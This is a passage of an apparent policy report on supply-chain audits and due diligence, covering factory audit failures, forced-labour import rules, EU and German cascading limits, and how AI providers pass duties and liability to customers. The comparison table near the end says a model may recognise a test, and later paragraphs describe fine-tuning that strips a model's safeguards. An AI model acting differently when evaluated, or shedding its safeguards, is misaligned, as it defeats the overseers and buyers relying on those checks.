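| Someone on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | about 5% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| Seven more training courses for the best-trained auditor | about one more violation |
| Unannounced visit | 0.2 more violations, possibly chance |

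More experienced teams also found more, though each extra year added less. A master's degree made no clear difference.

The effect of who pays appears much smaller than the 80% fall in Gujarat, but the two studies measured different things. Short and colleagues counted reported violations and had no independent re-checks. All their auditors worked for the same company, so the data cannot include factories that switched to a more lenient firm. Changing who pays may also do little if nobody re-checks the work. Critics of social audits often recommend unannounced visits, and the weak result for these visits is a reason for caution.

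Factories reported fewer violations with each successive audit, and about 2.8 fewer at the fourth than at the first. They may have fixed the problems, but they may also have learned what auditors look for.

### What the factory shows the auditor

An honest auditor can still write a false report if the factory supplies false information. Sarosh Kuruvilla of Cornell University studied this problem in *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* (2021). According to the Cornell team's summary in The Conversation, *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*, about 45% of 40,458 audits rested on falsified or unreliable information. The unreliable audits showed shorter working hours and much better compliance with wage laws than the reliable ones.

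China and India raise the overall rate to 45%. They supplied 31,652 of the audits, and more than half of those were unreliable. The rate for the other countries combined was at most about 27%. The Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’* gives 41% for clothing factories alone. The 45% is the share of audits from which a buyer could not tell whether the factory was breaking the rules, not the share of factories that were breaking them.

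*Why do labor standards in global supply chains fail to improve?* (Riles 2021), a book review, highlights the book's account of Chinese consultants who coach factories to pass audits. An auditor told Human Rights Watch that such consultants alter records, rehearse workers and unlock doors for the day of the visit. Transparentem's *Hidden Harm* (2021) gathers evidence of similar deception from its investigations in India, Malaysia and Myanmar. Human Rights Watch recounts that some factories there hid workers they appeared to be employing illegally.

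Audits can also miss abuses that leave few records, such as sexual harassment. ELEVATE, a large auditing firm, compared its audits with its own surveys of workers. In Bangladesh, 30% of workers surveyed had experienced or witnessed sexual harassment, but the audits recorded a rate of 0.18% for inhumane treatment, which includes harassment. In India, 28% of workers surveyed reported experiencing harassment, while 0.8% of audits detected inhumane treatment. The percentages are not strictly comparable, because one counts workers and the other counts audit findings. But a factory with hundreds of workers should be much more likely to have at least one case than any single worker is to report one, so the true gap is probably wider.

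### Ali Enterprises and Rana Plaza

Two disasters at audited factories, seven months apart, show that an audit can fail for quite different reasons.

On 11 September 2012 a fire killed about 260 people at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. A few weeks earlier the Italian company RINA had certified the factory to SA8000, a labour standard that covers health and safety. ECCHR's *RINA certifies safety before factory fire in Pakistan* explains that RINA had subcontracted the audit to a local company, RI&CA.

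The audit report described several safe emergency routes and enough firefighting equipment. According to Clean Clothes Campaign's *Complaint filed against Italian auditor for ignoring fatal flaws in garment factory* (2018), doors were locked, routes were blocked and the only available extinguisher did not work. The complainants also allege that nobody from RI&CA had entered the building. If so, the report was a fraud. If the auditors did visit, they overlooked or ignored faults, such as the locked doors, that anybody could have found.

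The cause of the fire remains unproven. In 2020 a Karachi court ruled that it was arson and sentenced two men to death, according to DW's *Pakistan sentences 2 men to death over garment factory fire* (2020). The Supreme Court acquitted both in June 2026 because the prosecution had not proved its case beyond reasonable doubt, according to The Express Tribune's *Top court acquits two MQM workers* (2026). The cause matters little for the audit, since a factory needs working exits however a fire starts.

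Rana Plaza, a building near Dhaka in Bangladesh that housed several clothing factories, collapsed on 24 April 2013 and killed more than 1,130 people. TÜV Rheinland, which also assessed the French maker of faulty breast implants, had carried out a social audit of one of the factories in June 2012. TÜV Rheinland's *Bangladesh* (2018) argues that the company bears no responsibility because the audit did not cover the building's structure. It says that the German government office that handled a complaint under the OECD Guidelines agreed, and found no evidence that auditors without training in structural analysis could have spotted the danger.

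This is a fair defence against the charge of missing the collapse, but also a good reason not to rely on such audits. An auditor could have honestly checked every payslip at Rana Plaza and still passed a factory that was about to collapse. ECCHR adds that the report nevertheless called the construction quality good. An auditor not competent to judge the structure should not have rated it, because a buyer could easily have taken the rating for an engineer's opinion. ECCHR also alleges that the auditors missed child labour and forced overtime, which were within the audit's scope.

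Surprise re-checks like those in Gujarat could have exposed a false report in Karachi. At Rana Plaza, a second team of social auditors would probably have missed the structural danger too. Protecting the workers there required a structural engineer and someone with the power to close the building. An engineer inspected cracks in the walls the day before the collapse and declared the building unsafe, but managers ordered the workers back inside the next morning.

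### Why audit theater persists

Audit theater means audits that produce certificates and reports without finding or changing what matters. The usual explanation is that auditors depend on the factories that pay them, and evidence from Gujarat supports this. But brands can also want a clean report. An auditor in Myanmar told Human Rights Watch that her supervisor cut a report from more than 20 findings to nine because the Japanese brand that had ordered the audit wanted the factory to pass. An auditor in Indonesia failed a factory for paying less than the minimum wage, and the brand hired another auditing firm.

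Having the buyer pay therefore only partly solves the problem. In Gujarat the money came from a fund with no interest in whether a plant passed, whereas a clothing brand may want a factory to pass because it has an order due next month. Audits of AI providers raise the same question of who should pay. A buyer that wants accurate results may do best to use its own staff. Palmarozzo (2023), in *Essays on Audit Program Design, Audit Quality, and Violation Resolution*, found that one clothing brand's own auditors recorded more violations than outside firms did.

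Brands also create some of the problems that their auditors look for. If a brand demands a lower price and faster delivery, a factory may make its workers do unpaid overtime and then falsify time sheets to pass the audit. Social auditors generally do not examine the prices and deadlines that the brand demanded.

An accurate report helps workers only if somebody acts on it. Transparentem found migrant workers at eight Malaysian factories who had lost wages to recruitment fees, a common sign of forced labour. Of the 46 brands it contacted that bought from these factories, 34 agreed to work on a remedy and eight contributed money towards repaying the workers. A study by Kuruvilla and others, summarised in Harvard Business School's *Field Opacity and Practice-Outcome Decoupling*, found that buyers' audit scores were not associated with better compliance on wages and hours in Chinese factories.

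Codes of conduct can still do some good. Toffel, Short and Ouellet found that they work best in countries with binding commitments to protect workers, a free press and active campaign groups. In those countries, somebody else is more likely to expose a factory that deceives its auditor.

### Why interviews fail in Xinjiang

Detecting forced labour depends on what workers say, because a person working under threat can look much like any other employee. Managers often tell workers that they will lose their jobs if the audit goes badly. One auditor told Human Rights Watch that when workers deny working overtime, he asks whether they went to the pagoda on Sunday, to find out if they worked that day. Interviews away from the factory work better, but only 10% of 250 fashion brands in a 2020 survey reported using them. Migrant workers may also owe money to recruiters abroad, whom an auditor never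 meets. One supplier in Thailand used 21 labour brokers, too many for two auditors to trace in a couple of days.

Off-site interviews protect workers from their employer but not from the state. In Xinjiang, in north-western China, the government has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and members of other mostly Muslim ethnic groups, and runs programmes that move them into factory and farm work. The Chinese government denies that this is forced labour and calls the programmes poverty relief. A worker who contradicts that to a foreign auditor risks detention, and her family may be at risk too. In July 2020 the US government warned companies that the authorities had reportedly detained or threatened auditors, and that some auditors had to use government interpreters.

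That September the *Wall Street Journal* reported that Bureau Veritas, TÜV SÜD, RINA, Sumerra and the certification scheme WRAP would stop labour audits in the region. This was the right decision. When every worker has to give the same answer, interviews provide no evidence either way, but a buyer might still cite the resulting clean report.

In December 2023, Volkswagen announced that an audit of its joint-venture site in Urumqi, Xinjiang's capital, had found no sign of forced labour among 197 employees. Markus Löning, whose consultancy managed the audit, acknowledged that workers could not speak openly in interviews and that the conclusion relied mainly on documents. The joint venture sold the site in 2024.

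### Reversing the burden of proof

The United States responded by no longer requiring customs officers to prove forced labour. Since 1930, US law has banned imports made with forced labour, but officers needed evidence about the goods in question. The Uyghur Forced Labor Prevention Act, in force since 21 June 2022, requires them to presume forced labour if any part of a product comes from Xinjiang or from a company on a government list. By early 2025 the list had 144 names.

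Suppose that customs officers stop a shipment of cotton shirts sewn in Vietnam. The importer has three options:

- It can show that the law does not apply, by tracing the cotton from the field through the gin, the spinner and the fabric mill to the factory.
- It can accept that the cotton came from Xinjiang and prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that nobody worked under compulsion. Without credible audits in the region, this is close to impossible.
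- It can give up and send the shirts to another country.

A shirt importer that cannot trace the origin of its cotton may therefore lose the shipment, whereas under the conflict minerals rule a phone maker that cannot trace its tin reports this and keeps selling phones.

By August 2025, according to the US Department of Homeland Security, customs officers had stopped more than 16,700 shipments worth almost $3.7 billion. They later released many of these shipments, so the total does not measure how much forced labour they found. Their value was less than 0.05% of US imports over those three years. If the law has had much effect, it has mainly been to make importers look for other suppliers in advance.

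Some of the trade has taken other routes. More of the stopped goods, by value, came from Malaysia and Vietnam than directly from China. In *Laundering Cotton* (2021), Laura Murphy and colleagues at Sheffield Hallam University identified 53 manufacturers in other countries that bought from Chinese companies using Xinjiang cotton and supplied more than 100 international brands. That was before the law took effect, but later tests suggest the cotton still gets through. Two laboratories, Stratum Reservoir and Applied DNA Sciences, tested products from US and international retailers between February 2023 and March 2024 and found traces of Xinjiang cotton in 19%. More than half of these products had labels naming the United States as the cotton's only origin. Parcels worth up to $800 also entered with few checks until the US government ended the exemption for them in 2025.

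Companies can also divide their production by customer. *Over-Exposed* (Alan Crawford and Laura Murphy, 2023) described solar manufacturers that kept a supply chain free of Xinjiang materials for American customers and used those materials in panels for everyone else. An American buyer may then get panels made without forced labour from a supplier that still uses it for other customers.

The European Union's ban on products made with forced labour applies from 14 December 2027 and should make this harder. It covers goods made anywhere, including in the EU. But the authorities bear the burden of proof, although they can decide on the available facts if a company refuses to provide information.

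### The Bangladesh Accord

The most convincing success in the clothing industry was the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which global unions and clothing brands signed in May 2013, after the Rana Plaza factory collapse. More than 200 companies eventually joined. The Accord covered about 1,600 factories and two million workers, and differed from an ordinary social audit in almost every respect.

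The Accord employed fire, electrical and structural engineers to carry out inspections with a narrow scope. Brands paid for the programme through a common fund and could not choose a factory's inspector. The Accord published every inspection report, with a deadline for each repair, so workers and rival buyers could see which repairs were unfinished. If a factory refused to make repairs, all the brands had to stop buying from it. In return, brands had to make sure that their suppliers could afford the work.

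The agreement was also legally binding on the brands. Two global unions took two of them to arbitration for failing to make their suppliers carry out repairs on time. Both cases ended in settlements, and one brand agreed to pay $2.3 million.

By the time a Bangladeshi body took over in 2020, factories had completed over 90% of the repairs identified in the first inspections, though many were years late. The figure cannot show how many lives the programme saved, because factories were not randomly assigned to it. But factories had replaced lockable exits with fire doors and strengthened weak columns. An engineer can verify both changes on a second visit, which makes them much better evidence than a rise in audit scores.

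Laura Boudreau's randomised trial, *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), supports part of the approach. It covered 84 factories that supplied members of the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety, a parallel programme run by mostly American brands. When the brands enforced a legal requirement for worker safety committees, compliance rose and safety improved slightly, with no sign of harm to wages or employment.

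The Accord model works best for hazards that remain in place during an inspection, such as a cracked column. It is less suited to harassment, because a supervisor who harasses women can behave well while inspectors are present. The brands also signed only after more than a thousand deaths had put them under intense public pressure. Re:Structure Lab's *Cooperation and Punishment in Private Regulation of Labor Standards* notes that none of the alternatives to ordinary private auditing, including enforceable brand agreements, has grown to a significant scale.

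### Palm oil certification

Palm oil provides a rare chance to measure what certification achieves, because satellites record forest loss whether or not an auditor reports it. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil (RSPO), a body of companies and campaign groups, certified about a fifth of the world's palm oil in 2017. Growers hire the auditors, so the scheme has the same conflict of interest as many factory audits.

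*Effect of Oil Palm Sustainability Certification on Deforestation and Fire in Indonesia* (Kimberly Carlson and colleagues, 2018) compared certified and uncertified plantations from 2001 to 2015. It estimated that certification reduced forest loss on certified plantations by about a third, from 9.8% to 6.6% of remaining forest a year, despite the conflict of interest. Growers volunteer for certification, so although the study adjusted for differences between the plantations, some of the effect may still reflect more careful owners.

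Certification saved little forest. Most plantations had already cleared nearly all their trees when they joined, and by 2015 certified land held less than 1% of the forest left on Indonesian palm oil plantations. Certification had no measurable effect on fires or on forest loss on peat, which releases large amounts of carbon when drained. The RSPO tightened its rules on clearing forest in 2018, so newer certificates may be more effective, but the growers with the most forest left to clear still have the least reason to apply.

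## Who ends up responsible when duties are passed along?

When a clothing brand makes a factory pay for its own audit, it moves part of its due diligence onto a weaker company. Companies usually do this through cascading, in which a company writes a duty into its contract with a supplier and requires the supplier to do the same with the next company in the chain. In physical supply chains, large buyers mostly pass duties to smaller suppliers, but in AI, large suppliers often pass them to smaller buyers, which lawmakers did not have in mind when they set limits on cascading.

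### How companies pass duties to their suppliers

Suppose a carmaker wants to keep forced labour out of the supply chain for its leather seats. It buys the seats from a seat maker, which buys leather from a tannery, which buys hides from farms. The carmaker gives the seat maker a supplier code with its labour rules, a questionnaire about how the seat maker follows them, and a contract in which the seat maker warrants that its whole supply chain complies. The contract may also include an indemnity, a promise to cover the carmaker's losses if the warranty proves false. The seat maker then asks the tannery to complete and sign much the same documents.

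The carmaker has good reason to pass its duties along. It has no contract with the tannery and can reach it only through the seat maker, and a supplier that might have to pay damages has a reason to check more carefully. But the tannery may have 30 employees and no means of inspecting farms. It signs the warranty because it would otherwise lose the order. If a journalist later finds forced labour on one of the farms, the carmaker can produce the warranty and claim damages from the seat maker, even though nobody in the chain ever visited a farm.

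The paperwork also multiplies. If a tannery has 40 customers and each asks 150 questions a year, it has to answer 6,000 questions, most of which are the same ones in different words.

### Germany's limits on cascading

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has applied since 2023 to companies with at least 3,000 employees in the country, and since 2024 to those with at least 1,000. Some of them made excessive demands on suppliers that the act does not cover. According to BAFA's *Collaboration in the supply chain*, a page by the agency that enforces the act, companies may not transfer their obligations to suppliers at all. The agency's longer guidance, *Collaboration in the supply chain between obliged enterprises and their suppliers* (2023), explains what this means for a company like the carmaker:

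- It cannot replace its own risk analysis with a supplier's guarantee that the supply chain is free of risk.
- It should not send every supplier the same sweeping questionnaire. It should ask low-risk suppliers for less and explain why it needs each piece of information.
- It can use suppliers' written declarations to help with monitoring, but they do not count as checks on their own.
- It must offer its own complaints procedure or join an outside one, and cannot simply point to a supplier's.
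- After a violation, it must propose a fair way to share the cost of putting things right. The split should reflect each company's resources, its influence over the culprit and its part in the violation.

BAFA can take action against companies that rely on blanket declarations. The act requires the carmaker to make a proper effort, not to guarantee a clean supply chain.

An insurer covered by the act could not rely on a signed statement from its software firm that no one was harmed in building the claims assistant. But the act concerns human rights and certain environmental harms, so it is much more relevant to the treatment of data labellers than to wrong answers about flood cover.

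The German government is now retreating from the law. In July 2026 the governing coalition agreed that only a few large companies should still have to examine human rights in their supply chains. The publicized number was 150 companies, according to *Reformpaket der Koalition* (van Rinsum, 2026). A month later, ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* reported that the economics ministry was systematically weakening BAFA's checks.

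### The EU directive before and after 2026

The EU's Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive (CSDDD) would have imposed similar duties across Europe. The EU adopted it in June 2024 and cut it back in February 2026, before any company had to comply. The amending directive is on EUR-Lex, the EU's law database, and the law firm Clifford Chance (2026) compares the old and new thresholds.

| | As adopted in 2024 | After the 2026 changes |
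|---|---|---|
| EU companies covered | Over 1,000 employees and €450 million worldwide turnover | Over 5,000 employees and €1.5 billion worldwide turnover |
| Other companies covered | Over €450 million turnover in the EU | Over €1.5 billion turnover in the EU |
| Last resort against a harmful supplier | End the relationship | Suspend the relationship |
| Routine review of measures | At least every year | At least every five years |
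| Civil liability | A common EU rule | Left to national law |
| Start | In stages from July 2027 | 26 July 2029 |

Clifford Chance estimates that the number of companies covered could fall by 70%. SOMO, a Dutch research group cited by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, counts 2,907 remaining companies. They belong to 1,447 corporate groups, a third of which have their headquarters outside the EU.

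The directive relies heavily on cascading, in which a covered company must obtain contractual commitments from its direct partners, and those partners must seek matching commitments from their own suppliers, according to the plain-language guide Jargonfree. The 2024 text included safeguards against large companies abusing this arrangement. According to extracts published by the Business and Human Rights Resource Centre, contracts with small and medium-sized suppliers must be fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory, and the Commission's model clauses should avoid transferring the directive's obligations to the supplier. The Commission now has until 26 July 2027 to publish guidance on those clauses.

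The 2026 changes also keep the useful rule that a company may still be liable under national law even if it used contract clauses or independent verification. But they drop the 2024 requirement that every member state let people sue a company that intentionally or negligently neglected its duties. A member state must now ensure full compensation only where its national law makes the company liable.

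The EU also limited what companies can ask their partners. A covered company first surveys roughly where severe harm is most likely, normally without questioning its partners. It then investigates those areas in depth, but may request only necessary information, and may question a partner with fewer than 5,000 employees only if it cannot reasonably get the answer elsewhere. This will spare the tannery many questionnaires, and headcount is a fair measure of bargaining power in the leather trade. But it is a bad measure in AI, where the rule would also protect a model provider with 4,000 employees, however rich the provider is and however much its customers depend on it.

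### What AI providers pass to their customers

A small software firm that builds on a leading AI model is one customer among thousands and usually has to accept the provider's standard terms. It lacks the bargaining power of a carmaker, which can threaten to buy its seats from another supplier.

Under their standard business terms in force in 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI both supplied their models "as is", without promising accurate answers, and made the customer responsible for deciding whether an answer was fit for its purpose. Both excluded most indirect losses and generally limited their liability to what the customer had paid over the previous 12 months. If the software firm pays €300,000 a year for the model and a failure costs it €5 million, it could recover at most 6% of its loss. It would first have to show that the provider had broken the contract, which is difficult when the provider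 has promised little.

Both companies offered an indemnity, but only for intellectual property claims. The provider will generally defend the software firm if a novelist sues because the assistant reproduced her work, but the firm must defend itself if someone sues because the assistant encouraged him to hurt himself. Microsoft offered similar protection for some of its AI services if customers used certain safeguards, such as content filters. Customers in turn had to indemnify the provider against some claims arising from their own products or misuse.

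Usage policies can pass on more work. In 2025 Anthropic's policy listed insurance claims and coverage decisions among its high-risk uses. A qualified professional had to review the results before they reached consumers, and consumers had to be told that AI was involved. These requirements would probably apply to the claims assistant. Reviewing 2 million conversations for one minute each would take about 33,000 hours a year, the full-time work of about 20 people. Review is a sensible precaution for decisions about cover, but it removes much of the reason to buy a chatbot. If the insurer skips it, the software firm may be breaching its own contract with the provider.

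In its 2025 model card for Llama 4, Meta similarly asked developers to do their own safety testing and tuning before releasing a product. It said its own tests could not cover every situation.

Providers have a decent case for much of this. A company that charges a few cents for a conversation cannot insure every customer against every loss, and it has never read the insurer's policies. Liability caps are also common in other cloud services. But the standard terms leave the customer with most of the cost of a failure, whether or not the customer had a realistic chance of finding it. The insurer could have caught a wrong answer about flood cover by reading transcripts, but it had almost no chance of finding a failure that happens once in 100,000 conversations.

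German and EU rules against passing duties on to suppliers are meant to protect small suppliers from large buyers, so they do little to help the software firm, which is a small buyer with a large supplier.

### When a customer takes on a provider's duties

The AI Act assigns duties according to what a company does with an AI system, so a customer can acquire a provider's duties without intending to. The Act treats systems used for purposes such as hiring or life insurance pricing as high-risk. Under Article 25, a company becomes the provider of a high-risk system if it puts its own name on the system, substantially modifies it, or changes another system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk. For example, the insurer would become a provider if it began using the claims assistant to set life insurance prices. It would then have to manage the system's risks, prepare technical documentation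 and show that the system met the Act's requirements.

The original supplier would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate and give the insurer the necessary information and technical access. It would not have to hand over its documentation if it had clearly specified in advance that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. A single clause in the supplier's terms could leave the insurer responsible for all the duties without much of the evidence it needs to meet them.

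A separate test covers companies that retrain the model itself. In guidelines published in July 2025, the Commission treated such a company as the provider of a new model if the retraining used more than a third of the computing power that went into the original. If the company cannot find out or estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other models. Even above the threshold, the company's duties cover only its own changes.

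The insurer would come nowhere near this. Suppose it retrains a model with 100 billion parameters on its 2 million conversations, at about 500 tokens each. A common estimate of the operations needed is six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens:

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ = 6 × 10²⁰

If training the original model took 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is about 5,500 times higher than this. The Commission has therefore exempted nearly all customers from duties they could not meet, but computing power is a poor guide to danger. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) cites research in which fine-tuning, or further training on a smaller set of examples, weakened a model's safeguards without the user intending it.

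Once the Act's postponed rules for high-risk systems take effect, Article 26 will require deployers of these systems to follow the instructions for use, put competent people in charge of oversight, make sure any data they control are suitable, and keep the system's logs for at least six months. If deployers have reason to think the system is dangerous, they must stop using it and tell the supplier and the authorities.

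The list is sensible because a deployer can do everything on it without knowing how the model was trained. But the list probably will not apply to the claims assistant, which is unlikely to count as high-risk.

### Who compensates the victim?

When a chatbot gives wrong information, the company using it can be held responsible, as a Canadian case shows. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told Jake Moffatt that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline argued in effect that the chatbot was responsible for its own words. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay him about C$800. It did not matter to Moffatt's claim who had built the chatbot. A claimant wrongly told that her policy excludes water damage would likewise turn to her insurer, which would then have to try to recover the money from its suppliers.

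Responsibility for an injury is harder to establish. In 2022 the European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive to help victims sue companies at fault, including deployers. It would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused what the AI did. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement.

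The EU's new Product Liability Directive will fill part of the gap. It covers products that reach the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software, including AI, as a product. Victims have to prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that anyone was careless. A court can order the manufacturer to disclose relevant evidence, and will presume a defect if the manufacturer refuses.

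If the assistant encourages a claimant to hurt himself and he does, he could sue the software firm and probably also the model provider, as the maker of a defective component. Neither could use a contract to limit what it owes him. The insurer might also count as a manufacturer if it presented the assistant under its own name. A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although countries can remove this defence. A provider with records from thousands of customers would find that argument harder to make than a small software firm.

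The directive covers death, injury, damage to private property and the loss of private data. It does not cover purely financial losses, so it does not help the claimant who got a wrong answer about water damage. It also leaves room for contracts between the companies, so if the victim recovers everything from the software firm, a liability cap in the firm's contract with the provider could stop it from recovering most of the provider's share.

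### *Mobley v. Workday*

A California case will help decide how far a company in the middle of the chain can leave responsibility with its customers. Workday sells software that employers use to handle job applications. Derek Mobley sued it in 2023, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him by race, age and disability when he applied for more than 100 jobs. In 2024 Judge Rita Lin let the case proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. If that theory succeeds, Workday could be directly liable even though the employers did the hiring.

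In June 2026, the judge again refused to dismiss discrimination claims against Workday, as Sellers (2026) reported in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*. Workday had also argued that California's civil rights laws did not apply to the case. According to Law360's *Workday Position In AI Bias Suit May Boomerang, Judge Says*, the judge found this "odd" because it seemed to expose the California company to the laws of every state and country where applicants lived.

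The latest dispute is over whether applicants can sue as a group. More than 15,000 have joined the age claim, and the proposed classes could include millions. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) describes two filings from 10 November in which Workday opposed group claims. Workday called itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions" at issue. It argued that two companies had built the three disputed features, and that each employer chose whether to switch them on and how to configure them. It also said there was no evidence the software had scored most of the people who joined. It added that applicants reported the same rejections and silences from 112 employers that had enabled a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not.

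The last point is serious, because an applicant rejected by a person can wrongly blame the software. But applicants cannot see which features an employer switched on, so they will struggle to prove that the software scored them. Workday's argument about the two developers and the many configurations shows how a long supply chain can protect every company in it. The more companies shape a decision, the harder it is for thousands of applicants to show that the same thing happened to all of them. The judge will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

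### How a weak downstream rule can backfire

Putting a safety duty only on the company that adapts a model can make the final product less safe. Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari (2025) showed this using game theory in *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation*. In their analysis, a provider first builds some safety into its technology, and the company adapting it then decides how much to add. Safer products earn more, and the two companies share the revenue.

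Let *a* be the safety the provider builds in, *b* the safety of the finished product and *s* the provider's share of the revenue. In the simplest numerical version, revenue equals *b*, and each company's cost is the square of the safety it adds:

Provider's profit = *sb* − *a*²

Specialist's profit = (1 − *s*)*b* − (*b* − *a*)²

Suppose the two companies split the revenue equally. Each extra unit of safety then earns each company half a unit of revenue, but costs more to add than the last. Without any rule, each company does best by adding 0.25 units of safety, so the product's total safety is 0.5.

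Suppose a regulator requires the specialist's product to reach 0.49, slightly below the existing level. The provider can then build in nothing and still be sure of a product at 0.49, because the specialist must supply the rest or leave the market. The specialist stays for a tiny profit, since its revenue is 0.245 and its cost is 0.2401. Without the rule, building in nothing would have cut the provider's profit from 0.1875 to 0.125, because the specialist would have added only its usual 0.25.

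Using the paper's formulas with an equal split gives these results:

| Rule | Provider builds in | Final safety | Provider's profit | Specialist's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| Specialist must reach 0.49 | 0 | 0.49 | 0.245 | 0.0049 |
| Specialist must reach 0.38 | 0 | 0.38 | 0.19 | 0.0456 |
| Provider must reach 0.5 and specialist 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

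With this split, any requirement between 0.375 and 0.5 reduces safety. Below 0.375, the provider earns more by carrying on as before. Above 0.5, the product has to become safer than it was, although the specialist still does most of the safety work.

In the paper's version of the 0.49 example, the companies bargain for the revenue split that maximizes their combined profit. The provider gets 88% of the revenue, the specialist makes no profit, and safety still falls to 0.49. Laufer and colleagues prove that some weak rule will backfire in this simple game under any split that gives both companies some of the revenue. In a larger example with one provider, three specialists and a separate measure of performance, a rule on the specialists alone made two of the three products less safe.

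The last row of the table shows why a company might welcome regulation. Both companies would earn more if both invested more, but neither can trust the other to do so. A rule that binds both solves this problem, doubling safety and raising both companies' profits.

These results are mathematical, and Laufer and colleagues do not test them on real companies. They depend on several assumptions:

- **Customers pay for safety.** In the model, a provider that builds in less safety normally loses revenue. For hidden properties, such as how well the provider guards its weights, customers may not notice any difference. A provider that was already investing nothing has nothing to cut, so a downstream rule cannot backfire in this way.
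- **The specialist can fill any gap.** One unit of safety added downstream is as good as one built in upstream. This is roughly true of instructions and filters, but the software firm cannot fix a rare fault that it cannot find. Here the model is probably too optimistic about downstream rules.
- **The regulator can measure safety and always enforces the rule.** If the specialist could meet the requirement with a certificate, the provider could cut its investment and nobody would make up the difference.
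- **The provider expects the specialist to comply.** It also knows the specialist's costs. A provider with thousands of customers cannot know all of theirs, and may keep investing to protect its reputation or because other rules require it.

The backfiring effect is therefore most plausible for visible behaviour that either company could improve, such as how often the assistant insults people. It is a good argument against regulating only the downstream company, but a much weaker one against giving that company any duties, since the best result in the table comes from regulating both.

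### The case for downstream duties

Deployers and integrators can cause harm that no provider could have foreseen, as when the software firm's privacy filter deleted the helpline number from messages to suicidal claimants. A duty on the provider alone would not have helped, and Laufer and colleagues warn that it could give specialists a "free pass" to profit from dangerous uses.

Williams and colleagues argue for placing duties on companies that modify models. Such a company can make a model more capable or weaken its safeguards, and either change can undo the provider's precautions. For example, a provider might train its model to refuse requests for help with chemical weapons, and a customer might then train it to comply. Providers cannot predict every such change. The argument does not cover companies that use a model unchanged, which are most deployers.

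But Williams and colleagues also recognise that downstream developers may know too little about the underlying model to find the risks they create. There are many such developers, from individuals to large corporations, and uniform duties could be too heavy for the small ones. The paper therefore recommends that regulators start by requiring providers to reduce the risks from modification, for instance by restricting some changes. Policymakers should also publish voluntary guidance for both providers and downstream developers, and add binding downstream duties only for developers that can still raise the risk to an unacceptable level. This order is reasonable, although providers could also use the restrictions to keep out competitors.

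Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026), in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, reach a similar view of companies that use AI in regulated industries such as finance. Microsoft, which sells AI models, funded the research. A bank may not know about a risk because its supplier kept it confidential or did not know about it either, or because the risk arose only when several companies' products were combined. Reed and colleagues would keep the bank primarily responsible but also hold its suppliers to account according to what each contributed, knew, controlled and could have prevented.

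For the claims assistant, this division would make the insurer responsible for giving distressed claimants no way to reach a human, the software firm for its filter, and the provider for dangerous model behavior that shows up only across millions of conversations. That is fairer than the division in the standard contracts. But after an accident, somebody would have to work out which part had failed, using records held by three companies that each have a reason to blame the other two.

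## Is a model provider comparable to a mine, smelter or factory?

The OECD adapted its AI guidance from a framework for ordinary supply chains. The adaptation works only to the extent that a foundation model provider resembles a smelter or factory. The table compares them from the position of a company near the end of the chain, such as a phone maker, a clothing brand or the insurer with the claims assistant.

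| Feature | Mine and smelter | Factory | Model provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suppliers and tiers | Thousands of mines and a few hundred smelters, many tiers away | Many per brand, some with subcontractors | A few leading companies, usually one or two tiers away |
| Direct contract | Rarely | Usually, with the main factory | Integrators have one; many deployers don't |
| Where the property lies | In how people mined and traded the ore | Mostly in how workers made the goods | Partly in the model, partly in the company |
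| Speed of change | Armed groups can take a mine overnight | Cracked walls stay put; working hours vary | New versions every few months, sometimes sooner |
| Buyer's leverage | Weak alone, stronger when many buyers use one list | Often strong | Weak for most customers |
| Cost of switching | Suppliers can change smelters | Brands can move orders elsewhere | Often weeks of engineering, with few alternatives |
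| Response to inspection | Traders can forge papers | Managers can falsify records and coach workers | Staff can withhold evidence, and the model may recognise a test |

Under OECD (2018) guidance for all industries, companies should rank suppliers by risk, however distant the relationship. One of its examples is an electronics company that flags businesses in conflict zones as high-risk although it has no contract with them. Likewise, the insurer can't ignore the model provider just because its only contract is with the software firm.

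### One examination could serve thousands of buyers

The small number of providers makes the supply chain much easier to trace. Most phone makers never find out which country their tin came from, but the insurer can learn which model its assistant uses by asking the software firm.

All customers of a given model version also use the same weights, so a dangerous tendency that an examiner finds in one copy exists in all of them. An audit of a smelter or factory covers only a sample of what buyers will receive, because the smelter's next shipment may contain ore from a different mine and the factory may send its next order to a subcontractor.

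Sharing the work makes very large tests affordable. A test of 3 million conversations could rule out a failure rate above one in a million, but people would need about 100,000 hours to mark them, and no insurer would pay for that alone. PitchBook (2026) counted more than 1,000 customers that each spend over $1 million a year with Anthropic. If 1,000 companies split the marking, each company's share would be about 100 hours.

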